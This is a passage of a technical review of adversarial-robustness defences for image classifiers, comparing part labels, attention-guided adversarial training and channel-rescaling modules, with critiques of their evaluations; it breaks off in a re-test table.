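On PartImageNet, the part models had more than 10 points higher robust accuracy than ResNet-50 baselines at any given clean accuracy, and up to 15 points higher clean accuracy at equal robustness. The comparison covered a range of trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, which matters because a defence can appear more robust by giving up clean accuracy, or more accurate by giving up robustness.

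### Why part labels might help

*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers an explanation that does not depend on human-like vision. Training tends to produce units that respond to an average of several features of a class, which makes the network easier to attack. With more detailed labels, the network is more likely to learn the features separately.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose a class has *k* features, which are directions in image space at right angles to one another, each with strength *r*, and an image contains one of them. A unit that responds only to that feature reaches zero after an ℓ2 perturbation of size *r*. A unit that responds to the sum of all *k* gives the same response to the clean image, but a perturbation can lower it along every direction at once:

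$$\text{distance to zero} = \frac{r^2}{r\sqrt{k}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With four features, the averaging unit withstands a perturbation only half as large. Giving a network labels for object parts could therefore make it more robust even if it uses the same pixels as before.

Such labels take a lot of work to make because someone has to outline every part in every training image. ROCK also needs a list of rules for each class. Li and colleagues found only two suitable datasets with a general range of objects, and had to drop some classes, such as cars with labels only for their side mirrors. However, they found that coarse outlines are enough, and shrank the part maps to 28 by 28 cells. Two-stage models such as Sitawarin et al.'s also have extra parameters to run at test time.

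*PartImageNet++ Dataset* notes that earlier part-based methods had been tested only on small, nonstandard datasets. It provides part labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses them to build a new part-based model. Unlike the smaller datasets, it allows direct comparison with the ImageNet networks on RobustBench.

### Part labels compared with edges

On photographs of varied objects, part labels have improved robustness more reliably than edges. Under attacks on the whole system, edge-based defences beat adversarial training by a few points on clothing and faces but trailed it by 7 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5 on ImageNet. The larger gains with edges were against attacks that ignored the edge detector. In the studies by Li and colleagues and Sitawarin et al., adversarially trained part models beat comparable networks without part labels on every dataset.

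The edge-based and part-based results are not fully comparable, because Sun and colleagues used edge-based networks instead of adversarial training, while the part models were used alongside it. Borji combined edges with adversarial training, but nobody attacked that combination using BPDA to approximate gradients through the Canny edge detector.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning parts. The adversarially trained baselines in Li and colleagues' study learned from class labels alone, while ROCK also learned where the object was. Without adversarial training, marking whole objects accounted for about two fifths of ROCK's improvement on Pascal-Part-C at 1/255. Adversarially training a network on outlines of whole objects would show whether the parts matter or whether the object's location is enough.

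## Experiments that train attention onto the object

Part labels show a network where the object is, but people have to draw them. Guiding training with an attention or saliency map takes less work, and the map is usually discarded afterwards. When it is, a standard white-box attack such as AutoAttack tests the complete defence, as with CAP, the contour method for lung scans. These methods also train on attacked images, so the useful measure is the gain over the same adversarial training without the map's guidance.

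### Losses on the attention map

Wu and colleagues had found that attacks succeed more often when a network's attention misses part of the object, and that successful attacks move the attention map. They turned each finding into a loss. The rectification loss is meant to make the map cover everything the network relies on. During training, the method blacks out every pixel where the Grad-CAM map is above its average, then classifies what is left. If *a*(*x*) is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and *x′* is the attacked image, the loss is

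$$L_r = -\big\|f(x)-f\big(x\odot(1-a(x))\big)\big\|_2 - \big\|f(x')-f\big(x'\odot(1-a(x'))\big)\big\|_2$$

where *f* gives the network's predictions. The network does badly on this loss if the leftover image still supports the original answer. The preservation loss compares the clean and attacked attention maps, *M*(*x*) and *M*(*x′*):

$$L_p = \|M(x)-M(x')\|_1 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{classification}} + \beta L_r + \gamma L_p$$

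The best results came with α, β and γ in a ratio of about 8 to 4 to 1.

The rectification loss does not specify where the object is. The threshold that turns the map into a mask has no usable gradient, so the loss cannot move the map directly. It can only train the network to ignore everything outside the current map. If the map covers just a dog's ear, the network can satisfy the loss by ignoring the rest of the dog.

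On MNIST, the method slightly outperformed PGD adversarial training, with 90.09% accuracy compared with 88.37% under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3 (about 77/255). On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues trained only against StepLL, a one-step attack that aims at the least likely class. Accuracy under StepLL rose from 66.29% to 76.59%, but accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 0.36%, compared with 0.02% for one-step adversarial training alone. The PGD budget was about 25/255, three times the usual size, and the CIFAR-10 comparison did not include a network trained against PGD.

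Even the gain under StepLL may not come from the attention losses. The defended network trained on images from two rounds of the attack. When it trained on images from only one round, it scored 77.7% on clean images and 62.4% under StepLL, both lower than the scores for one-step adversarial training without the attention losses. But removing either attention loss from the complete method lowered accuracy considerably.

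A second early method, published in 2022, keeps both the attention maps and the class scores stable. Li, Goodman and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added two penalties to PGD adversarial training:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\|S(x)-S(x')\|_2 + \beta \sum_j \left\| \frac{Q_j(x')}{\|Q_j(x')\|_2} - \frac{Q_j(x)}{\|Q_j(x)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

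Here *S* is the list of class scores (logits), and $Q_j$ is a spatial map of the activations at layer *j*. Dividing each map by its length makes the penalty depend on where the activation is, not how strong it is.

The white-box test used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The attention penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.1% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy from 83.2% to 83.5%. TRADES, which compares predictions but not attention maps, reached 49.0% under AutoAttack with 82.1% clean accuracy, although it took about 40% longer to train. The white-box results do not include a model trained with both penalties.

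Li and colleagues tested the combination against attackers who did not have its trained weights. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, it kept 50% accuracy against an attack with a budget of 0.5 (about 128/255), compared with 34% for PGD adversarial training. But that budget allows an attacker to turn every photograph flat grey, which would limit accuracy to about 6% if the flowers were equally common, so the attack was far from the strongest possible.

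The same experiment shows that attention on the right parts does not guarantee accuracy under attack. At a budget of 0.25, the network trained with the attention penalty alone had much stronger activation on the flowers' distinctive parts than the one trained with score pairing alone (0.56 versus 0.15), but it was less accurate (41% versus 47%). PGD training without either penalty reached 55%.

### Two opposite ways to divide the budget

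Other methods use the map to decide how strongly to attack each part of a training image. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 6/255 on one quarter of each image and 12/255 on the rest. Moving the 6/255 quarter from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00%, and accuracy under PGD from 46.75% to 47.69%. One network per setting is little evidence, but the result suggested that changing where the budget is larger or smaller could improve accuracy without changing the total.

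Their method, PART, keeps the full budget where the network's attention is high and lowers it elsewhere:

$$\max_\delta\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \begin{cases} 8/255 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is important} \\ 7/255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PART uses ordinary adversarial training for the first 20 of 80 passes through the training images, because an untrained network's attention map is not a useful guide. It then computes a Grad-CAM map for each image, marks the important pixels and runs PGD with the two limits. PART works with any form of adversarial training that uses attacked images, including TRADES and MART, a variant that gives different treatment to images the network already misclassifies.

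Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed almost the reverse. Their method, SIP-AT, leaves the salient region completely unperturbed during training and attacks only the rest. If *M* is 1 on salient pixel values and 0 elsewhere, the training perturbation becomes

$$\delta' = \delta \odot (1 - M(x))$$

*M* is either a hand-drawn outline or the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half the total input gradient of a separate, adversarially trained network. At test time the attacker can change every pixel.

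The argument for SIP-AT starts from the useful but non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which adversarial training discourages a network from using. Redgrave and Czajka assume that the features worth keeping are mostly in the salient region. If Δ′ is the set of perturbations that leave this region alone, a feature *f* remains useful during training when

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta'(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

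Every robust feature passes this test, but so do some fragile ones, which by definition an unrestricted attacker can reverse. The theory therefore predicts better clean accuracy but gives no reason to expect greater robustness.

Redgrave and Czajka call the two strategies "antithetical", and the main text of the PART paper supports that description. However, the pseudocode in its appendix reverses the main text's rule by lowering the budget for pixels whose importance is above the threshold. This is probably a mistake, since the method diagram agrees with the main text. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, PART would be a very mild version of SIP-AT.

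### What happens to fragile features

The two methods also weaken the training attack by very different amounts. To first order, an attack's strength is proportional to the total input gradient. With computed maps, SIP-AT leaves unperturbed the pixel values that make up at least half of that total. If the network being trained has similar gradients to the network that supplied the map, this weakens the attack about as much as halving the budget to 4/255. PART reduces the budget by one eighth on only part of the image, so it weakens the attack by less than an eighth.

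The linear model of Dobriban and colleagues, in which the most robust classifier ignores pixels whose average signal $\mu_i$ is weaker than the budget, shows what follows. If training uses a separate budget $\varepsilon_i$ for each pixel, the weights become proportional to

$$\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max\big(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon_i,\; 0\big)$$

Suppose an object has 100 strong pixels with an average signal of 20/255 and 1,600 weak ones with an average signal of 5/255. The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 100/255. The weak pixels are useful together, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse the average signal in every one of them.

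| Budget in training | Weights, strong and weak pixels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 everywhere | 12 and 0 | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| 8/255 on strong pixels, 7/255 on weak ones | 12 and 0 | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| 4/255 everywhere | 16 and 1 | 99.2% | 80.9% |
| Object left unperturbed | 20 and 5 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

Lowering the budget on the weak pixels to 7/255, as PART might, changes nothing, because their signal is still smaller than the budget. If training leaves the whole object unperturbed, the classifier uses the weak pixels again. Its clean accuracy improves, but an attacker with the full budget reduces its accuracy to chance. Training with a budget of 4/255 on every pixel has a similar but milder effect and requires no map.

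In this model, no division of the training budget resists an 8/255 attack better than a uniform budget of 8/255. A real gain in robustness would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of training a deep network or the network's tendency to overfit.

Most of the SIP-AT results fit this prediction. Redgrave and Czajka trained each network at 8/255, except in the spared regions, and tested it with AutoAttack at several budgets. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34, SIP-AT raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07%. Compared with plain adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 1.2 points higher at 1/255, about equal at 2/255, and 9 points lower at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate up to 2/255 and less accurate from 4/255 upwards. A smaller training budget would produce the same pattern, but the six training methods compared did not include training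 at 4/255 everywhere, which would have been an informative control.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbation budgets matter more because people can notice larger perturbations. In their study, 330 people correctly identified more than 80% of the photographs perturbed at 8/255 but very few of those perturbed at 1/255. The participants knew that some images had been altered and were looking for signs. The argument also applies only where a person checks the images.

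On a set of 200 bird species, a ResNet-50 trained with hand-drawn outlines of the birds reached 52.28% clean accuracy and 5.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Computed maps gave 57.21% and 1.64%, and plain adversarial training gave 34.63% and 4.59%. The computed maps protect the pixel values with the largest gradients from the training attack, even when those pixels show the surroundings, such as a hummingbird feeder. They therefore probably weaken the attack more than the outlines do, which would explain both the higher clean accuracy and the lower robustness.

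PART's results are also consistent with the model. Combining PART with three kinds of adversarial training on three datasets raised clean accuracy in all nine cases, by 1.5 points on average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by an average of 0.4 points. When the maps were updated only every ten passes to save time, the average gain in clean accuracy grew to 2.4 points and the gain under AutoAttack shrank to 0.1. If clean accuracy improved because the maps located the important pixels correctly, out-of-date maps should have made the gain smaller.

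Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that allowed changes of 12/255 in important regions and 8/255 elsewhere. After 100 steps on CIFAR-10, PART kept 36.84% accuracy and plain adversarial training 36.72%. They found no signs of gradient masking. For example, accuracy fell from 76.31% after one step of PGD to 43.65% after 20, and to 0% when the size of the changes was unlimited. The experiments did not include a version that reduced the limit for the same number of pixels chosen at random, which would show whether the map matters.

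### Subtracting the background or widening the view

PART and SIP-AT change the attack used in training, while DHAT changes the predictions that the network learns to match. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) presents DHAT, which builds on UIAT. UIAT uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. It trains the network to make similar predictions for attacked images and inverse adversarial examples.

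Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that this can teach the network to use the background. As they strengthened the helpful perturbations, a UIAT network's attention spread further into the background than that of a network with plain adversarial training, but covered the foreground no better. They defined the foreground as only the area with high class activation on the clean image, and the background as everything else.

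DHAT estimates the background's contribution and subtracts it. It blacks out the foreground of the inverse adversarial example and runs the remainder through the network. Let *z* be the class scores for the whole inverse example, $z_B$ the scores for its background alone, and *z′* the scores for the attacked image. The alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z - z_B)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z')\big)$$

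where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A further loss rewards the network for producing scores that the background's scores do not explain:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = -\left\| z - \frac{z\cdot z_B}{\|z_B\|^2}\, z_B \right\|$$

DHAT adds both to the adversarial training loss with equal weight.

Suppose the network scores an inverse example 8 for "sheep" and 3 for "dog", and scores the grass alone 5 and 2. Subtracting the grass's scores leaves 3 and 1, so the first loss trains the network towards giving the attacked image an 88% probability of "sheep" instead of 99%. The original pair of scores also points in almost the same direction as the grass's pair, so the second loss pushes the network to find evidence that the grass does not supply.

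In the example, subtracting background scores also makes the training targets less confident, which can reduce overfitting no matter which part of the image the subtracted scores came from. A control could make the targets less confident by the same amount without using a mask.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 7.92 points higher on training images than on test images with UIAT, and 3.51 points higher with DHAT. DHAT raised test accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.93 points over UIAT, so most of the reduction in the gap came from fitting the training images less closely.

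The best evidence that location matters comes from comparing masks from different sources. Some masks come from SOLO and SAM, segmentation models that outline objects, and others from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which estimate which pixels influenced a prediction. The results are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Source of the mask | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
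| None (UIAT) | 82.94% | 52.17% |
| Grad-CAM | 83.95% | 53.10% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.97% | 53.04% |
| SOLO | 84.26% | 54.93% |
| SAM | 85.65% | 56.38% |

Better outlines brought larger gains, up to 4.2 points under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell sharply when a higher threshold put much of the object in the "background", which also suggests that the choice of region matters. Masking a random region of the same size would test this more directly.

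Some of the paper's other figures need checking. One table gives UIAT's gap as 9.38 points instead of 7.92, and lists clean accuracies as accuracies under PGD. In tests with extra generated training images, all seven methods are exactly 2.50 points more robust on CIFAR-10 with the larger network than with the smaller one. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to differ so uniformly, so those results are not reliable evidence for DHAT.

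In *AGAIN*, Yin, Yao and colleagues proposed widening the area a network relies on. They found that, on CIFAR-10, the share of a class activation map exceeding half its maximum averaged 54.86% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 51.80% for an adversarially trained one, with a similar difference for another architecture. They argued that adversarial training makes a network concentrate on too few features, which then work less well on new images.

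To test this, they erased the regions that the ordinary network used and the robust one did not. Among images that the robust ResNet-18 had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 84.4% on clean images and from 76.9% to 72.3% on attacked ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that these regions matter for clean images but barely affect robustness. However, the robust network was evidently using them, since erasing them made it misclassify about 16% of the clean images. The comparison also lacks a control that erases a random region of the same size.

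AGAIN widens the view by borrowing from another class. During training, it multiplies the features *A* in a late layer by two sets of class weights, one for the correct label *y* and one for a randomly chosen label *y′*:

$$\hat A = \alpha\, A\, W^{y} + (1-\alpha)\, A\, W^{y'}, \qquad 0.5 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It also blends the averages and spreads of features from different images to make the features more varied. Yin and colleagues reported higher accuracy than earlier methods on both clean and attacked images. But the blending is separate from the wider view, so the full method's gain does not show how much the wider view helps.

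Part of AGAIN stays in the network after training. A small extra classifier predicts a label from the late layer, and the network uses that label's weights to rescale its features. An adaptive attack should therefore target this classifier as well as the final prediction.

AGAIN adds evidence from a wider area, while DHAT removes evidence from the background. These approaches appear to contradict each other, but both could work because a wider area can include more of the object. Wei and colleagues found that networks lose features shared between classes as robust overfitting sets in, and AGAIN's random labels might help preserve them.

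Alternatively, the exact region may matter little, and both methods may help mainly by making the network less likely to overfit. DHAT's results with better masks count against this, at least for DHAT.

PART and SIP-AT are harder to reconcile on where the training attack should be weaker. PART is based on the assumption that the network should learn to withstand attacks on important pixels, and that training can be slightly weaker elsewhere. SIP-AT is based on the assumption that important pixels carry fragile information too valuable to lose. The main results can be explained without either assumption, because weakening the training attack in any region lets a network recover some fragile features there. Both methods could therefore raise clean accuracy even if neither weakens the attack in the best region.

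In *Rect-ViT*, Kang and Song (2025) applied attention correction to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each as a list of numbers called a token. They noticed that some tokens unrelated to the object remain active when an adversarially trained transformer classifies an attacked image. Rect-ViT uses gradients for the relevant class to adjust the activations as the network makes its prediction. Across four attacks, robust accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.72 on Imagenette. An adaptive attack would have to include the correction because it is part of the prediction.

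### Gains over plain adversarial training

The table shows each focusing method's results. The brackets give the change from the same adversarial training without the method. DHAT is compared with UIAT because the accuracy tables don't include plain adversarial training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack across repeated runs, first without the focusing method and then with it. The budget is 8/255 except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

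| Method and baseline | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty, PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.5% (+0.3) | 48.4% (+2.3) | not given |
| PART, PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.42% (+0.84) | 41.74% (+0.11) | 0.22, 0.04 |
| PART, TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.36% (+1.20) | 45.97% (+0.92) | 0.12, 0.06 |
| PART, MART | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78.67% (+1.85) | 45.19% (+0.09) | 0.06, 0.04 |
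| PART, PGD | SVHN, ResNet-18 | 93.14% (+2.08) | 45.67% (+0.19) | 0.05, 0.13 |
| PART, PGD | Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 44.87% (+1.36) | 10.76% (+0.23) | 0.14, 0.06 |
| SIP-AT, PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.34% (+7.95) | 35.10% (+6.70) | 0.22, 0.29 |
| SIP-AT, PGD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 86.07% (+2.22) | 36.50% (−9.02) | 0.62, 0.37 |
| SIP-AT, PGD | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.97% (+4.99) | 11.79% (−2.97) | 0.14, 0.04 |
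| SIP-AT, PGD | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 63.93% (+6.54) | 13.00% (−4.23) | 0.11, 0.07 |
| SIP-AT with human outlines, PGD | Birds, ResNet-50 | 52.28% (+17.65) | 5.04% (+0.45) | 0.12, 0.05 |
| SIP-AT with computed maps, PGD | Birds, ResNet-50 | 57.21% (+22.58) | 1.64% (−2.95) | 0.12, 0.08 |
| DHAT, UIAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.95% (+1.01) | 53.10% (+0.93) | not given |
| DHAT, UIAT | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.14% (+1.49) | 30.17% (+1.14) | not given |
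| DHAT, UIAT | ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.90% (+3.26) | 41.70% (+1.52) | not given |

PART's gains in clean accuracy are much larger than the variation between its three runs, but most of its robustness gains are not clearly larger. The 0.11 points it added to PGD training on CIFAR-10 are 11 images out of 10,000, and the baseline alone varied by twice that. The 0.92-point gain with TRADES is a clear improvement. PART improved robustness in all nine comparisons that used regularly updated maps, so a small real benefit is likely. The gains and losses with SIP-AT are both far larger than the differences between its five runs.

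The gains from DHAT and from the attention penalty of Li and colleagues cannot be compared with variation between runs. DHAT beat UIAT on six combinations of dataset and network, so chance alone is unlikely to explain its gain. But DHAT also leaves out UIAT's method for stabilising the inverse examples, so its masks may not account for the whole difference.

A model can also score higher under attack because it classifies more clean images correctly, even if those answers are no harder to overturn. Dividing accuracy under AutoAttack by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survive the attack. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, PART left this share at about 50%. DHAT with Grad-CAM barely changed it on CIFAR-10, from 62.9% to 63.3%, and slightly lowered it on ImageNet, from 64.1% to 63.3%. These methods mainly recovered clean accuracy, with little change in robustness.

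Li and colleagues' attention penalty raised the share from 55.4% to 58.0%, and using SAM's outlines in DHAT raised it from 62.9% to 65.8%. SIP-AT reduced it from 54.3% to 42.4% with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

SIP-AT's best result, a gain of 6.70 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, depends on an unusually weak baseline. Plain adversarial training scored 28.40% under AutoAttack in that experiment, compared with 41.63% in the PART study and 46.1% in Li and colleagues' study, for the same kind of network, dataset and budget. Redgrave and Czajka also ran PART on this network, and it gained 6.49 points, almost as much as SIP-AT, although it chooses pixels by the opposite rule. With the WideResNet, plain adversarial training scored 45.52%, and both methods reduced robustness by at least 9 points.

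## Experiments that suppress or rescale internal features

Some defences focus a network by adding a small module that rescales its internal features before classification. Several rescale whole channels, which are the maps that individual filters produce. The modules stay in the network after training, so an adaptive attack has to account for them.

The four modules described here all build on adversarial training. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD adversarial training and a budget of 8/255.

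### Channels that attacks switch on

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, measured the average activity of each of the 512 channels just before the output layer. In an ordinary network, attacks raised the channels' overall activity, activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated, and weakened some of the usual ones. Adversarial training mostly removed the rise in overall activity, but attacked images still activated about 150 of the rarely activated channels.

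In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ranked the channels by their output-layer weights for the correct class. Even after adversarial training, attacks over-activated many channels that count against that class. This is unsurprising, since strengthening these channels is one way to lower the correct class's score. Both groups built modules to test whether suppressing such channels would make the network more robust, which the over-activation alone does not show.

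### Letting the predicted class choose the channels

Channel-wise activation suppressing, or CAS, adds an auxiliary classifier partway through the network. The classifier learns a weight $M_k^c$ for each channel *k* and class *c*, and predicts a class from the channel averages. The module then multiplies each channel $f_k$ by its weight for a single class:

$$\tilde f_k = M_k^{c}\, f_k, \qquad c = \begin{cases} y \text{ (the correct label)} & \text{in training} \\ \hat y \text{ (the auxiliary prediction)} & \text{at test time} \end{cases}$$

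If an attack has fooled the auxiliary classifier, the module strengthens the evidence for the wrong class. Suppose three channels detect whiskers, floppy ears and fur, and the auxiliary classifier gives them weights of 2, 0 and 1 for "cat" and 0, 2 and 1 for "dog". Suppose also that the output layer uses the same weights. This simplification is reasonable because Bai and colleagues found that the two classifiers can make very similar predictions.

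| | Clean photograph of a cat | Attacked photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers, ears, fur | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Auxiliary scores | cat 2.1, dog 1.1 | cat 1.5, dog 1.9 |
| Class that sets the weights | cat | dog |
| Final scores | cat 3.7, dog 0.5 | cat 0.5, dog 3.3 |

The module widens the correct class's lead on the clean image from 1.0 to 3.2, but on the attacked image it turns a narrow error into a clear one. It also misleads attackers who follow only the final scores. As long as the module picks "cat", it multiplies the ear channel by zero, so these attackers see no benefit in strengthening the ears, even though doing so would make the auxiliary classifier switch to "dog".

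Bai and colleagues attacked the final and auxiliary predictions together, with a fixed balance between the two. CAS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.50% to 48.88%. Its gains were much larger under a per-pixel version of C&W, which targets the gap between class scores. With TRADES as the base training method and each network at its best checkpoint, CAS raised accuracy under C&W from 50.46% to 67.77%, but under AutoAttack only from 48.28% to 48.40%. The same CAS network was less accurate under one-step FGSM (63.94%) than under the iterative C&W attack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

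Yan and colleagues then varied the balance between the predictions and attacked each module separately. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD for CAS and for their own defence, CIFS. Adversarial training alone scored 46.62%.

| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Final and auxiliary predictions, balanced as in training | 49.76% | 51.23% |
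| Both auxiliary predictions | 47.06% | 51.45% |
| First auxiliary prediction only | 45.29% | 54.96% |
| Second auxiliary prediction only | 87.87% | 52.30% |

CAS was more accurate when only its final prediction was attacked than on clean images (86.73%), so the attack failed completely. Attacking the first module reduced accuracy below that of adversarial training alone.

### Scoring channels with two classes

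CIFS, short for channel-wise importance-based feature selection, reduces the dependence on a single guess. A small probe network *A* first predicts class scores from the features *z*. CIFS then measures how much each channel contributes to the two highest scores, adding up the gradients over all positions *p*, and converts the results into weights:

$$g_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top 2}} \sum_p \frac{\partial A_i(z)}{\partial z_{k,p}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j)}, \qquad \bar z_k = m_k z_k$$

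Using two classes helps because attacks often leave the correct class in second place. For a network with adversarial training alone, the correct class ranked first on 46.62% of the PGD images and in the top two on 71.71%. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, every attack that fooled the probe also fooled the final classifier. With two classes, an attack on the probes alone left the probes' accuracy at 48.72% and the final classifier's at 54.96%.

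The weights can still change abruptly. In the last block of layers, the probe is linear, so its gradients do not depend on the image, and the weights depend only on which two classes score highest. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, so this block has only 45 possible sets of weights, and no gradient guides an attacker from one set to another. A more direct attack than those Yan and colleagues tried would aim to push the correct class out of the top two.

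Under the paper's strongest attacks, CIFS raised accuracy from 46.62% to 51.23% against 20-step PGD and from 44.72% to 48.70% against 100-step PGD. Under a reduced AutoAttack, with two kinds of attack and 2,000 images, accuracy rose from 44.00% to 46.20%.

Much of this gain came from preventing robust overfitting. These figures are from the end of training, when the network without CIFS had lost some of its robustness. At their best checkpoints, the two networks had almost equal accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with 49.76% for CIFS and 49.47% for adversarial training alone. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, CIFS lowered accuracy from 54.17% to 52.03%. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy at the end of training from 48.83% to 43.65%.

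### Repairing features instead of deleting them

Ilyas and colleagues had shown that non-robust features can help a network classify images. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that suppressing such features wastes information. Their module, FSR, gives each value in the feature map *f* a robustness score *r* and turns the scores into a mask. It then passes the values with low scores to a small repair network *R*:

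$$m = \sigma(r/\tau), \qquad f^- = (1-m)\odot f, \qquad \tilde f = m\odot f + f^- + (1-m)\odot R(f^-)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function and τ is 0.1. Training adds random noise to *r*. The first two terms of the output add up to the original feature map, so FSR keeps all of it and adds a correction where the mask is low.

Two extra losses train the module to separate the features and repair the non-robust part. The first requires an auxiliary classifier to predict the correct class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. The second requires it to predict the correct class from the non-robust part after repair.

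With FSR, accuracy rose from 48.22% to 52.47% under 20 steps of PGD and from 44.11% to 46.41% under AutoAttack, but accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.02% to 81.46%. Combining FSR with TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, and combining it with MART raised it by 2.3 points.

Kim and colleagues chose a smooth mask because a binary one could hide gradients from an attacker. But with τ at 0.1, the mask is nearly binary. A score of 1 gives a mask value of 0.99995, where the derivative is more than 5,000 times smaller than at a score of zero, so an attacker learns little about how to change the mask. Using a larger τ only when computing gradients, as in BPDA, would be a simple way to strengthen the attack.

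### Amplifying harmful features during training

Activation Amplification and Attenuation, or A3, dates from June 2026 and uses one mask in two opposite ways. It selects channels with a smooth mask like FSR's, then compares the total size of the selected activations, $s_2$, with the total for all channels, $s_1$:

$$q = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad a_k = q\,m_k + (1-q)(1-m_k), \qquad z_k^{\text{att}} = z_k(1-a_k), \qquad z_k^{\text{amp}} = z_k(1+a_k)$$

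If the selected channels account for 500 of a total of 1,000, *q* is about 0.9. The attenuated version multiplies the selected channels by 0.1 and the others by 0.9. The amplified version multiplies the selected channels by 1.9 and the others by 1.1.

The network classifies images with the attenuated version and uses the amplified version as a bad example during training. One loss penalises the network if it does worse on an attacked image with attenuation than on the clean image with amplification. Another makes the attenuated scores for clean and attacked images more similar to each other and less similar to the amplified scores.

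*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* includes a test that separates the effect of this training from that of rescaling at test time. Every row of the table except the first uses the same trained network.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
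| A3, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| A3, selected channels deleted | 85.04% | 51.02% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
| A3, amplified | 84.16% | 50.38% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| A3, attenuated (normal use) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

The complete method gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and most of the AutoAttack gain remained with the module switched off. Rescaling at test time added 7.1 points under PGD, 0.7 under C&W and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Even the amplified version, which was presented as a bad example, was more robust than adversarial training alone.

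The likely reason for the large PGD gain is that attenuation makes the network less confident. The average confidence of its correct answers on clean images was 71%, compared with 84% for adversarial training alone. PGD here follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} P_j\,\big(\nabla_x S_j - \nabla_x S_y\big)$$

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class *j* in proportion to that class's probability. If one wrong class scores 4 points higher than another, it gets about 55 times the weight. Halving all the scores reduces this ratio to about 7, so the attack is spread across more classes. C&W targets the highest-scoring wrong class, and AutoAttack's DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, so both are less affected.

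A3 passed several standard checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell with more attack steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack did less damage than the gradient-based attacks. However, none of these checks targeted the mask. Even AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of such a module. K-winners-take-all kept about 19% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for that defence reduced its accuracy to 0%.

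### Re-tests by other researchers

Each study that introduced a new module also re-tested earlier ones. The table gives the results for models adversarially trained with PGD, with the change from the same study's baseline in brackets.

| Module | Tested by | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Its developers | 86.79% (+2.52) | 48.88% (+2.38) | 44.74% (+2.84) |
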